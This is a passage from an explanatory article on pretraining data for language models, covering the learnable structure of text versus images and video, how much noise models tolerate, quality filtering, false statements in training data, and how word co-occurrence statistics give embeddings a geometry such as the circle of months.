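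Web text had the most structural information, chess came second and the pictures had the least, although they contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random to the models, mostly the exact shade of each pixel. The redundancy that He and colleagues pointed out lets a model guess that a patch of sky is light grey, but not whether it is shade 201 or shade 203. So much of a picture is either too easy to predict or impossible to predict, with little in between. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all three datasets, including the text.

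This comparison uses the same number of tokens and the same amount of computation, which a test of the claim about information density requires. The result supports the claim, but for tiny pictures, small models and a learner that had to predict every pixel.

### Estimates for a trillion tokens

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws, formulas that describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data D has the form (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. If computing power is unlimited, the area under this curve gives

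structural information = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

A small β means that the loss falls slowly and the model still has something to learn after a very long time. For text β is 0.285, while for images and video it lies between 0.4 and 0.82. With their constants and a trillion tokens, the formula gives the following amounts, converted to bits:

| A trillion tokens of | Structural information (billion bits) | Remaining surprise (trillion bits) |
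|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2.7 |
| Images, compressed tokens (32 × 32) | 14 | 4.8 |
| Images, compressed tokens (16 × 16) | 14 | 6.1 |
| Video, compressed tokens | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Images, pixels (32 × 32) | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Images, pixels (16 × 16) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Images, pixels (8 × 8) | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Text comes out 6 to 7 times richer in learnable information than compressed images, 12 times richer than video and 18 to 68 times richer than pixels. The researchers' own estimates also put text first and images last. They assume a limit of 10²⁵ operations, about what Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Video has less of both kinds of information than images of the same resolution, probably because each frame resembles the one before.

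According to the formula, about 30 to 70 trillion compressed image tokens would contain as much structure as one trillion tokens of text. For video, the figure is almost 7,000 trillion, because its high β means each additional token adds very little.

These numbers are rough, and the ranking is more believable than any of the ratios. The constants for images and video come from scaling laws that Tom Henighan and colleagues fitted to generative models in 2020, whereas those for text come from a separate project two years later. Finzi and colleagues had to correct the older constants because the two projects counted parameters differently. The fits also look unstable, since β rises from 0.57 to 0.82 and then falls to 0.40 as the pictures get larger. Tokens also differ from row to row. A text token is several characters long and a pixel token covers a tiny part of a picture, so a trillion of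 each are equal only in the processing they require.

### Vision needs more data

Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, trained models from scratch on text and images together. For each amount of compute, they searched for the combination of model size and amount of data with the lowest loss. The best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. With 100 times as much compute, the best choice for language alone would be about 11 times as much data and a model about 9 times as large, compared with 18 times as much data and a model only 5 or 6 times as large for vision alone.

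The amount of visual data needed for each token of text grows with model size. It is 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, and 51 times as high for one with a trillion. The researchers note that giving vision its ideal share at a trillion parameters would take more data and computation than developers now use to train on language.

We would expect this if each visual token taught a model less, because it would then take more tokens to fill the same number of parameters. Another of their results fits this explanation. They trained a model with 256 "experts", small sub-networks of which each token uses only a few, and the model learned which experts to send each token to. Many more experts specialised in text than in images, even though the training procedure encouraged the model to use all of them equally. However, models of this type also narrowed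 the gap between the two exponents from 0.10 to 0.05, so how much visual data a model needs depends partly on its design.

Adding video also made almost no difference to how well these models predicted text. When Tong and colleagues added hundreds of billions of tokens of video to 520 billion tokens of text, the model predicted ordinary web text very slightly better than one trained on the text alone, and a collection of less familiar writing very slightly worse.

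### Whether pixels are a fair test

LeCun answers that predicting pixels is the wrong task. As The Next Web explains it, a video contains so much unpredictable detail that a model trained to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. He proposes training a model to convert a scene into an abstract representation and to predict only that representation. A model given video of a tree in the wind could then predict that the branches will sway without predicting the position of each leaf.

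Unpredictable details such as leaves should not affect an image's structural information, which by definition counts the length of the program and not the remaining surprise. But a model has limited computing power, and it will probably use much of it on textures and edges, which affect every pixel, before it learns about objects, since learning about them lowers the loss only a little. The low score for pixels may therefore reflect what today's models can extract from pictures more than what the pictures contain.

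The compressed tokens come from a separate network that replaces patches of an image with entries from a learned list, which discards some fine detail. At the same grid size, they have about three to four times as much structural information as pixels. Finzi and colleagues think this is because the model can concentrate on higher-level structure. Some of the increase may also be because each compressed token covers several pixels, so a trillion tokens cover more pictures than a trillion pixels do. Text still has more than six times as much structural information as the compressed tokens.

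Tong and colleagues compared encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers before the main model receives it. Models were better at both answering questions about images and generating them when they used "semantic" encoders, which keep what is useful for recognising the content, than when they used autoencoders, which are built to reproduce the picture as exactly as possible. In a test of whether generated images respected facts about science and culture, models with semantic encoders scored three to four times as high. Models given raw pixels did worse at generation but came fairly close on the questions, so the researchers still consider raw pixels promising if models get larger.

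The encoder they chose, SigLIP 2, complicates the matter because its developers trained it on images with captions, so the features it extracts depend partly on what people wrote about pictures. Two of the other semantic encoders were trained without captions, so captions are not the only way to obtain features of this kind. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), David Fan and colleagues trained one of these two, WebSSL, on images without any text.

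LeCun's objection is therefore partly right. Models learn more from images if they don't have to predict every pixel, and comparing text with pixels exaggerates the difference between what people can say and what they can see. But the objection doesn't show that images would provide more learnable information than text under fair conditions. None of these experiments measured the structural information that a model gains by predicting abstract features. It isn't obvious how to measure it, because a good encoder has already learned a great deal from images, and that information should count too. Text is already encoded in the categories of its vocabulary, so a language model doesn't have to learn them from pixels.

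### What the structure is good for

A dataset can be full of structure that is useless for a given task. Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure counts how much a model has learned, regardless of subject. A model trained on a billion chess games may have learned a lot, but nothing that helps it answer questions about geography. Models can extract comparatively few bits from video, but those bits could include what a robot needs to pour a cup of tea, which even a very large collection of text might not contain.

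There is some evidence that learning more structure tends to help anyway. The researchers trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position written either before or after the moves. Models that saw the position first had to work out how the game could have led there. They had a higher loss but absorbed more structural information. The same thing happened when the researchers hid part of the input, so that models had to infer it. After a little further training, both kinds of chess model solved puzzles equally well, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The models with the higher loss transferred better to this second task, which is a good reason not to judge training data by its loss alone.

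In another case, a program chose a language model's training text by favouring the sources the model was currently learning from fastest. This raised the structural information compared with ordinary sampling, and the model also did better on seven tests. But the method changed both which texts the model read and how much it learned from them, so the improvement may have more than one cause.

All these measurements concern what a model learns from scratch. The comparison looks different for a model that already knows a lot. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent AI agents 160 tasks on computers and simulated robots, each with an arbitrary rule, such as which items to select or in what order to stack objects. An agent received the rule either as a written description or as a video of a person following it. Three of the agents were also tested without the rule, and none succeeded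 more than 8% of the time.

On the computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 82% of the time with either text or video, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 76% of the time with text and 77% with video. The four weaker agents did better with text, by 6 points on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, succeeded 24% of the time with text and 15% with video. Text had the largest advantage on rules that a viewer has to infer, such as which procedure to follow, and no advantage on rules whose effect is visible in the finished work, such as a format.

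The experiment shows that a strong enough learner can get the same lesson from a recording as from a sentence that states it. The weaker agents often seem to have copied what they saw. On 13 of the computer tasks, Liu and colleagues tested the agents both in the situation from the video and in a new one with the same rule. The success rate of the four weaker agents fell from 85% in the original situation to 46% in the new one, while the two strongest stayed above 85% in both. The experiment does not show that video would have been equally good for training these agents, because a single rule contains very little information and they had already learned from huge amounts of data.

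## How much noise text contains and how much a model tolerates

Much of the text that language models train on comes from web pages, and many of these are low quality. Some are lists of image file names, and others repeat "Buy now!" from top to bottom. Developers discard most of this material before training because they expect it to make the model worse. Recent experiments suggest that large models can tolerate a lot of it, and that false text that reads like good text is the more serious problem.

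### Four kinds of noise

Random characters get into training data through decoding errors, neglected websites and strings such as hash codes, which computers use to identify files. Other pages contain real words in a scrambled order, or the same few phrases over and over. Irrelevant text, such as a page in Finnish for a model that will only write English, is well formed but doesn't help with what the developer wants from the model. Text can also be fluent and relevant but false, like the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

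Some kinds of noise can be recognised sooner than others. A reader who sees "htb hqovl bwdws" knows that English prose is unlikely to follow, and a model can likewise learn different predictions for gibberish and for prose. But the words "The capital of France is" don't show whether the next word will be true, so the model has to give the same probabilities for that word whether the page is right or wrong.

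### From the web to a training set

Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) built a public dataset, DCLM-Baseline, starting from about 200 billion pages, or 240 trillion tokens, that the Common Crawl web archive had collected before 2023.

They first extracted the text from each page's code, leaving out menus and footers. In the lecture *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*, Shankar, one of the dataset's developers, gives the example of a New York Times article about antiques markets. Common Crawl's version opens with the newspaper's site index and closes with its terms of service, while the stricter extraction starts with the article. Models trained on the stricter text scored 24.1 on a set of 22 tests, compared with 20.7 for models trained on Common Crawl's version. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

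Next, simple rules removed pages that were not in English, came from blocked addresses, were too short, repeated themselves or contained too few common words such as "the" and "of". The developers then deleted paragraphs and pages that mostly duplicated earlier ones. Finally, they scored every remaining page with a classifier, a small program they had trained to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web pages, and kept the top 10%. The good examples were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and answers by GPT-4 and other models to a wide range of instructions.

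| After this stage | Share of the original pages left |
|---|---|
| Simple rules | 19.9% |
| Removal of duplicates | 13.7% |
| Classifier | 1.4% |

The 98.6% of the web that was filtered out is not all noise. The language rule alone removed about half of the pages, and many of those were presumably good pages in other languages. Duplicates are not necessarily bad either. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), pages in DCLM-Baseline that had many copies were likely to be better than the rest. The classifier also removed nine-tenths of the pages that had passed every other test.

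Even so, about three in five of the English pages broke one of the other rules, so the raw web contains a lot of noise. If training text contains little, that is partly because developers removed it, not just because of how people write.

### Random tokens

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same design as GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 8 billion tokens of web text, adding random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text was 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. Part of this increase arose because the models trained with noise saw less clean text in the same number of steps. The difference shrank when the researchers compared models after equal amounts of clean text. On text from Wikipedia and scientific papers,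 the models trained with noise predicted better than the one trained without it.

They explain this by asking when it would pay a model to get better at predicting noise at the expense of clean text. Let α be the share of noise in the data, p_c the probability that the model typically gives to the right token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that lowering p_c by a small amount ε would raise p_n by ε/k. This adds (1 − α) × ε/p_c to the average loss and subtracts α × ε/(k × p_n), so it lowers the loss only if

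α/(k × p_n) > (1 − α)/p_c

Random tokens are spread over about 50,000 possibilities, so no adjustment makes any one of them much more likely, and k is therefore very large. Ru and colleagues show that k is at least on the order of 1/p_n. If k × p_n is 1 and p_c is 0.05, noise would have to make up more than 95% of the data before the trade was worthwhile. The derivation leaves out limits on training time, which is one reason noise still makes real models slightly worse.

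It also assumes that noise and clean text do not overlap, meaning that no opening words could come from both. A model can then improve its predictions for one without changing those for the other. Ru and colleagues point out that the same reasoning helps explain how a model can learn many languages at once, even though text in one language is close to noise for someone who reads only another.

A low loss didn't guarantee good results on later tasks. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' representations for four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. A linear classifier averaged 71.2% accuracy on the representations of the model trained on clean text and 71.3% on those of the model trained with 20% noise. Noise that used only a narrow range of the vocabulary raised the loss less than fully random tokens did, but accuracy fell to 69.8%. The difference disappeared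 with a more flexible classifier, so the information was probably still in the representations, but in a form that a linear classifier could not extract as well.

Noise can do much more damage when it is mixed into ordinary pages. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens between the tokens of real documents, often choosing from a set of only five. Some training runs diverged, meaning the loss jumped well above its earlier minimum and stayed there. They ran each setting 20 times with different random starting points. No runs on clean text diverged, but 15% of the runs of a 35-layer model did when the data contained 5% noise. Divergence was more likely when the set of noise tokens was smaller, but it didn't matter which tokens were in the set.

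Larger models diverged more often than smaller ones, mainly because they had more layers, so size doesn't protect a model from every effect of noise. However, Zhang and colleagues left out a common technique for stabilising training. Divergence is also easier to spot than a falsehood the model has learned, because the loss jumps, and a developer who sees this can stop the run and clean the data.

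Noise may also waste part of a model's training. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found signs that models learn to use corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens. To counter this, they first trained a model briefly on 65 million artificial tokens that looked random but followed simple hidden rules. When they then trained it on noisy text, it gradually relied less on the corrupted tokens. At a billion parameters and 15% noise, a model trained this way needed 49% less text to reach the same final loss as one that skipped the artificial tokens.

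### Training on the unfiltered web

Random tokens are only a small part of what filters remove. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filters are necessary. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on them, however long it trained. They ran five filters on a "pool" of 670 million tokens sampled at random from Common Crawl.

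| Version of the pool | Share of tokens left | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 |
| Enough common English words | 50.4% | 338 |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 |
| All the simple rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% | 87 |
| All the rules, no duplicates, classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% | 14 |

Models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on an unfiltered pool of text and on five filtered versions of it, with the longer runs passing through the data many times. Each model's score was its average loss on three cleaner datasets. The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six training datasets when little computing power was used and the best when the most was used. The model with 15 million parameters always did better with any of the four looser filters than with the unfiltered pool. Models with at least 330 million parameters did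 better on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version once training was long enough, and the largest model trained on the pool reached the lowest loss of all, 3.37 nats per token.

The pool did better partly because it is bigger. Fourteen million tokens, however good, are very few for a model with a billion parameters. When Mohri and colleagues increased DCLM-Baseline to 100 million tokens, training on the pool still gave better results, but the pool remained almost seven times as large. The result shows that adding discarded text eventually helps more than repeating the selected text more times, but not that discarded text is as good token for token. Much of the discarded text was also ordinary writing in other languages, which may teach a model something that carries over to English.

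The researchers then added junk on purpose. In one test, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together. In another, they took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words on each. The smallest model did worse with either kind of junk. At 330 million parameters, models with added shuffled pages overtook the one trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens of training, except for the model with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages can help because words that belong together, such as "France" and "Paris", still occur on the same page. Random strings contain no such associations, but they did less harm as the models grew, and a small amount helped slightly.

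To estimate whether the whole web would be better training data unfiltered than in its RefinedWeb version, Mohri and colleagues compared the two versions on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text became better after about one pass through the smallest pool and about ten passes through the largest. For a model with 80 million parameters, it never became better on the largest pool. They fitted two formulas to these results, one for training with 600 tokens per parameter and one for four passes through the data. Both predict that the full 240 trillion unfiltered tokens would become better than the RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ operations.

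That is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest training runs, according to the estimate they cite, and ten times the amount projected by 2030 in a forecast they mention. With four passes through the data, using that much computation would require a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters. Their own prediction also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, and it doesn't cover the stricter DCLM-Baseline filter. For now, developers training on web text have good reason to filter it.

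### How a larger model keeps noise apart

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad data in components that do not interfere with those for good data. They show how this could work in a much simpler learner, which multiplies an input by a matrix to predict an output. The matrix has a limited rank r, the number of independent patterns that it can store. The data come from several tasks, and the inputs for different tasks point in separate directions, so the input always reveals the task. The lowest possible average squared error is then

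σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ) + unpredictable remainder

The numbers σ(1) to σ(ρ), ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes to the outputs, taking into account how often it occurs. The best matrix stores the r strongest patterns, and its error consists of the patterns it has no room for, plus whatever is unpredictable.

Suppose text contains three patterns, with squared contributions of 4 for ordinary prose, 3 for spam and 1 for a rare fact. A matrix of rank 2 stores the prose and the spam but leaves out the fact. If a filter removes the spam, the same matrix has room for the fact. A matrix of rank 3 stores all three patterns, so the filter brings no benefit.

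This is consistent with earlier experiments on synthetic data. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that junk in the training data greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store, by a factor of up to 20 according to Guo and colleagues. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is far more complicated than one matrix, so the analogy matches the experiments but does not yet explain what happens inside a model.

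Like Ru and colleagues' derivation, the explanation requires that the model be able to tell from the input which kind of text it is reading. Mohri and colleagues found that this fails on the first token of a document, because no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled. On first tokens, the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage over the one trained on the pool alone. Mohri and colleagues expect larger models to have the same difficulty. It matters little in practice, because a few more words are usually enough to recognise a shuffled page.

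### What filters select

At present scales, filtering saves a lot of computation. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that models trained on 38 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier selected for educational content, performed about as well as models trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. Filtered text can also be worth repeating. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found that up to ten passes through DCLM-Baseline could beat a single pass through a less strictly filtered dataset ten times its size.

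But strict filters leave less text for long training runs. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discarded 90% of the data, which makes them a poor fit for runs as long as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. They built a larger dataset, partly by relying less on simple rules. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested how much of that dataset to keep, and found that the top 3% worked best for runs of 10²⁰ operations and the top 30% for runs of 10²³. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that bigger models benefit from looser filters, although the runs in this test did not repeat any data.

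The benefit of a classifier also depends on what it selects. When DCLM's developers used Wikipedia as the example of good text, the trained model scored 35.7 on their tests, compared with 41.0 for the instruction answers and Reddit explanations. Shankar says that they don't really know why. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, have part of an answer. An ideal classifier ranks pages by the ratio

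frequency among the good examples / frequency on the web

Suppose recipes make up 10% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while physics explanations make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratio of the first share to the second is 1 for recipes and 20 for physics, so the classifier ranks physics far higher, even though recipes are five times as common among the good examples. It therefore favors pages that are more typical of the good examples than of the web.

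Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as they kept a smaller share of the web. But for most sets of good examples, the models' loss on the examples fell at first and then rose. In two cases, strict selection made the models worse at predicting the examples than training on unfiltered text did. The models got better at the examples least like ordinary web pages and worse at the others.

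In another experiment, researchers built a set of "good" text large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. They then used the same set as examples for a second classifier and trained a model on the top 1% of the text it selected. That model answered 53.8% correctly, so the text a classifier selects can be better training data than the examples of good text it learned from.

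Nait Saada and colleagues also compared this selection with a clear case of noise, using datasets in which varying shares of the pages had their tokens in random order. Models trained on a cleaner mixture generally predicted a more heavily shuffled one better than models trained on that mixture itself, except when the cleaner text had no shuffled pages at all. The cleaner mixtures were therefore easier to learn from. The classifier's rankings did not follow this pattern. The researchers conclude that these rankings have more to do with style and subject, and that models trained on the selected pages do better because those pages resemble the test questions.

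A better test score after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the discarded pages were noise. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* also found that strict filtering made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks, possibly because the filter's score was only a rough proxy for quality. Nait Saada and colleagues advise using such filters to remove bad pages from a large collection rather than to search for a small, perfect one.

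### False statements in good prose

None of the filters in DCLM-Baseline checks whether a page is true. Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks like good text to harm models of any size, because the same words lead to different answers. In a simple model they propose, an answer's probability is its share among similar passages in the training data. If nine such passages name Paris as the capital of France and one names Copenhagen, Copenhagen gets a probability of 10%. Researchers can test this by training models on contradictory answers.

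The same model gives a formula for when a filter helps. Let P be the share of similar passages with the right answer, t the share of these that the filter keeps, and f the share of the wrong ones that it keeps. The filter then changes the surprise at the right answer, in bits, by

log₂(P + (1 − P) × f/t)

When P = 0.9, a perfect filter (f = 0) lowers the surprise by 0.15 bits. A filter that keeps 2% of the right passages but 4% of the wrong ones, perhaps because it favours confident prose, raises the surprise by about 0.14 bits. When most passages are already right, filtering can help only a little, and a strict filter can easily do harm.

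To see how often the web is wrong, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from exam questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. They had a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither. These are the average numbers of pages per question:

| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it |
|---|---|---|
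| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Most pages did neither, but at least 92% of those that took a side were right. The study was small, and the researchers chose subjects with very rare keywords so that they could find relevant pages. People who write about a particular gene usually know something about it. A search for vaccines or the moon landings would probably find many more pages that were wrong.

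The claim that text works because it contains little noise is therefore mostly wrong about gibberish and partly right about falsehoods. Large models can learn well from data with a lot of gibberish and spam if training remains stable, so removing it mainly saves computation and leaves small models more room for facts. Being larger doesn't help a model in the same way with a false sentence that reads just like a true one. The model may still recognise some falsehoods from the surrounding text, for example if it is written in the style of a conspiracy website. Otherwise it depends on most writers getting the fact right. They seem to do so for exam questions about biology, but may not for a popular myth.

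## How patterns of word use become a geometry of meaning

A large language model can learn something even from web pages whose words are in random order, because "France" and "Paris" still occur on the same page. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words with similar contexts have similar meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you know a word by the company it keeps. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Counts of neighbouring words capture more than similarity. When a program converts them into vectors, the months of the year form a circle and place names form a rough map. Researchers can now prove why this happens for simple word embeddings.

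### From counts to vectors

Suppose we count how often the names of four cities occur near three other words in a newspaper. These counts are invented:

| | herring | olives | mayor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Malmö | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Madrid | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Seville | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 150 | 300 |

The raw counts partly reflect how common the words are. "Copenhagen" occurs near "mayor" more often than near "herring", but so does every other city. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count we would expect if the words were independent:

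PMI = log₂(observed / expected), where expected = row total × column total / overall total

For "Copenhagen" and "herring", the expected count is 100 × 75 / 300 = 25. The observed count is 40, so the PMI is log₂(40/25), or 0.68 bits. For "Copenhagen" and "olives", the PMI is log₂(10/25), or −1.32 bits. "Malmö" has the same PMI with both words although it is half as common, and "mayor" has a PMI of 0 with every city.

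PMI therefore removes part of the reporting bias in text. If journalists wrote about Malmö ten times as often but in the same way, its PMI values in a large collection of text would hardly change. But PMI can't correct for writers' choices about which things to mention together.

Factorising the table means finding a short vector for each word so that the vectors of a city and a context word, multiplied number by number and summed, give their PMI. Here two numbers per word are enough:

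| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen, Malmö | (1, −0.32) |
| Madrid, Seville | (−1, −0.32) |
| herring | (1, 1) |
| olives | (−1, 1) |
| mayor | (0, 0) |

For "Copenhagen" and "herring", the result is 1 × 1 + (−0.32) × 1 = 0.68, which is the correct PMI. If we keep only the first number of each vector, every PMI value is still right to within 0.32 bits, and the cities still fall into a northern and a southern pair. Copenhagen and Malmö get the same vector even though we never counted how often they occur together. A real table has tens of thousands of rows and columns, and a program keeps perhaps a few hundred numbers for each word.

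Latent semantic analysis, introduced in 1990, applied this method to a table of words and documents. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which learns vectors without building a table. It goes through a text and adjusts the vectors so that neighbouring words have a high dot product and randomly chosen pairs have a low one. Its vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. For example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen.

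Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec factorises a PMI table anyway. During training, it converts the product of two vectors into a probability that the pair is real. If a pair turns up n times as a real example and m times as a random one, the best probability is n/(n + m), and the product that gives this probability is log(n/m). With k random examples for every real one, m is k times the expected count, so the best product is

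PMI − log k

With one random example per real one, "Copenhagen" and "herring" would turn up 40 times as a real pair and about 25 times as a random one, and the best product would be log₂(40/25) = 0.68 bits, which is their PMI. With five random examples per real one, they would turn up about 125 times as a random pair, and the best product would be log₂(40/125) = −1.64 bits, which is their PMI minus log₂ 5.

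This proof requires vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table exactly. Real word vectors are much shorter and can't reproduce every entry, so the proof doesn't show which parts of the table they preserve.

### The patterns that word2vec learns

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a simpler formula that is almost the same while the vectors are small, and they chose particular weights for frequent and rare pairs. With these two approximations, they proved that the vectors factorise a table with the entries

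M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

Here P(i, j) is the share of all neighbouring pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i)P(j) is the share we would expect if the words were independent. For moderate associations, M* is almost equal to PMI with a natural logarithm. "Copenhagen" and "herring" have an M* of 0.46 and a PMI of 0.47 nats. But if two words never occur together, their PMI is minus infinity, while M* is only −2. A program that fits the PMI table wastes much of its effort on such pairs.

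Any table of this kind is a sum of patterns, which mathematicians call eigenvectors. A pattern φ gives every word a score, and it has a strength λ, its eigenvalue. It adds λ × φ(i) × φ(j) to the entry for words i and j. An embedding with 200 numbers per word keeps the 200 strongest patterns, and each number in a word's vector is

√λ × φ(word)

The model learns the patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. In Wikipedia text, the first three correspond to biography, government and geography. Words such as "council" and "republic" are closest to the government pattern, and words such as "bay", "north" and "located" are closest to the geography pattern. By about the hundredth pattern, no topic is recognisable.

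The approximations reduce accuracy only slightly. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec got 68.0% right, the simplified model 65.1% and a direct factorisation of M* 66.3%. Factorising the PMI table directly gave 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative values set to zero. Finding the strongest patterns in M* is therefore enough to explain the shape of a group of word vectors.

### Why the months form a circle

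In 2026 Karkada and colleagues found that, for the names of the months in English Wikipedia, M* depends almost entirely on the time between two months. January and February, for example, co-occur about as much as November and December, after allowing for how common each name is. M* falls roughly exponentially as the months get further apart around the year.

Four months are enough to see what follows. Suppose that M* is 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for months three apart and 0.4 for months six apart:

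| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| April | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| July | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| October | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so renaming every month as the next one in the list would leave the table the same. Shifting a pattern by one place therefore gives another pattern of equal strength. For example, the pattern with scores 1, 0, −1, 0 contrasts January with July. Multiplying it by January's row gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the rows for April, July and October give 0, −0.6 and 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.6, so the pattern has a strength of 0.6. Its shifted copy, 0, 1, 0, −1, contrasts April with October and has the same strength.

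Two more patterns complete the table. One gives all months the same score and has a strength of 2.6, and the other alternates between 1 and −1 and has a strength of 0.2. After we scale each pattern to unit length and multiply by the square root of its strength, the months have these vectors:

| | Shared by all | January–July | April–October | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.22 |
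| April | 0.81 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| July | 0.81 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.22 |
| October | 0.81 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The first column is the same for all months, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two columns space the months evenly around a circle of radius 0.55, in calendar order. The last column raises January and July and lowers April and October, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringles crisp. Researchers had already found this saddle shape inside large language models.

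With all twelve months, the patterns are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year. Leaving out the part they all share, the vector of the month m steps after January is

(a₁ cos 30°m, a₁ sin 30°m, a₂ cos 60°m, a₂ sin 60°m, …)

The two yearly waves have the same size, a₁, because one is the other shifted by three months, so the months lie on a circle rather than an ellipse. Symmetry guarantees the waves but doesn't determine their order; the yearly waves come first because co-occurrence falls steadily as the months get further apart. If it falls exponentially on a scale of three months, each yearly wave accounts for about three times as much of the variation as a twice-yearly one.

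Real vectors come close to this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The typical step from one month to the next was 31° around the first circle, where the theory predicts 30°, and 66° around the second, where it predicts 60°.

### The circle without the months' own co-occurrences

Writers often mention neighbouring months together, as in "from March to April", which could explain the circle. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set the 144 entries for pairs of months to the value for independent words. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they did not change the text. The vectors, with 1,000 numbers per word, still formed a circle in the right order. The products of the months' vectors also came close to the original entries.

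The order of the months can be recovered from the other words that occur near them. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more with August. If January and February both occur often near "ski" and seldom near "beach", their vectors will be similar even if the two months never appear in the same sentence. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

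The researchers explain this with a model in which each word i has a favourite time of year, tᵢ. Its probability at time t is

P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and falls towards the opposite season. Averaged over a year, the co-occurrence of two words then depends only on the time between their favourite dates. Every seasonal word strengthens the yearly pattern, so its strength grows with the number of such words. The removed entries are always 144, out of 625 million in a table for 25,000 words. With enough seasonal words, removing them barely changes the strongest patterns.

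The vectors have to be short, because vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the gap. Short vectors keep only the strongest patterns and use them to fill the gap. A model can therefore learn from text that February is close to March without ever reading that it is. This is more general than a reader inferring what a writer left unsaid, because no single sentence needs to imply the fact.

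### Timelines and maps

Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues found such a curve for the years 1700 to 2020, both in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. The coordinates are again waves, but they don't have to complete a whole number of cycles.

A linear probe can recover the year because waves of different lengths, added in the right proportions, approximate a straight line. On a scale from −1 to 1, for instance,

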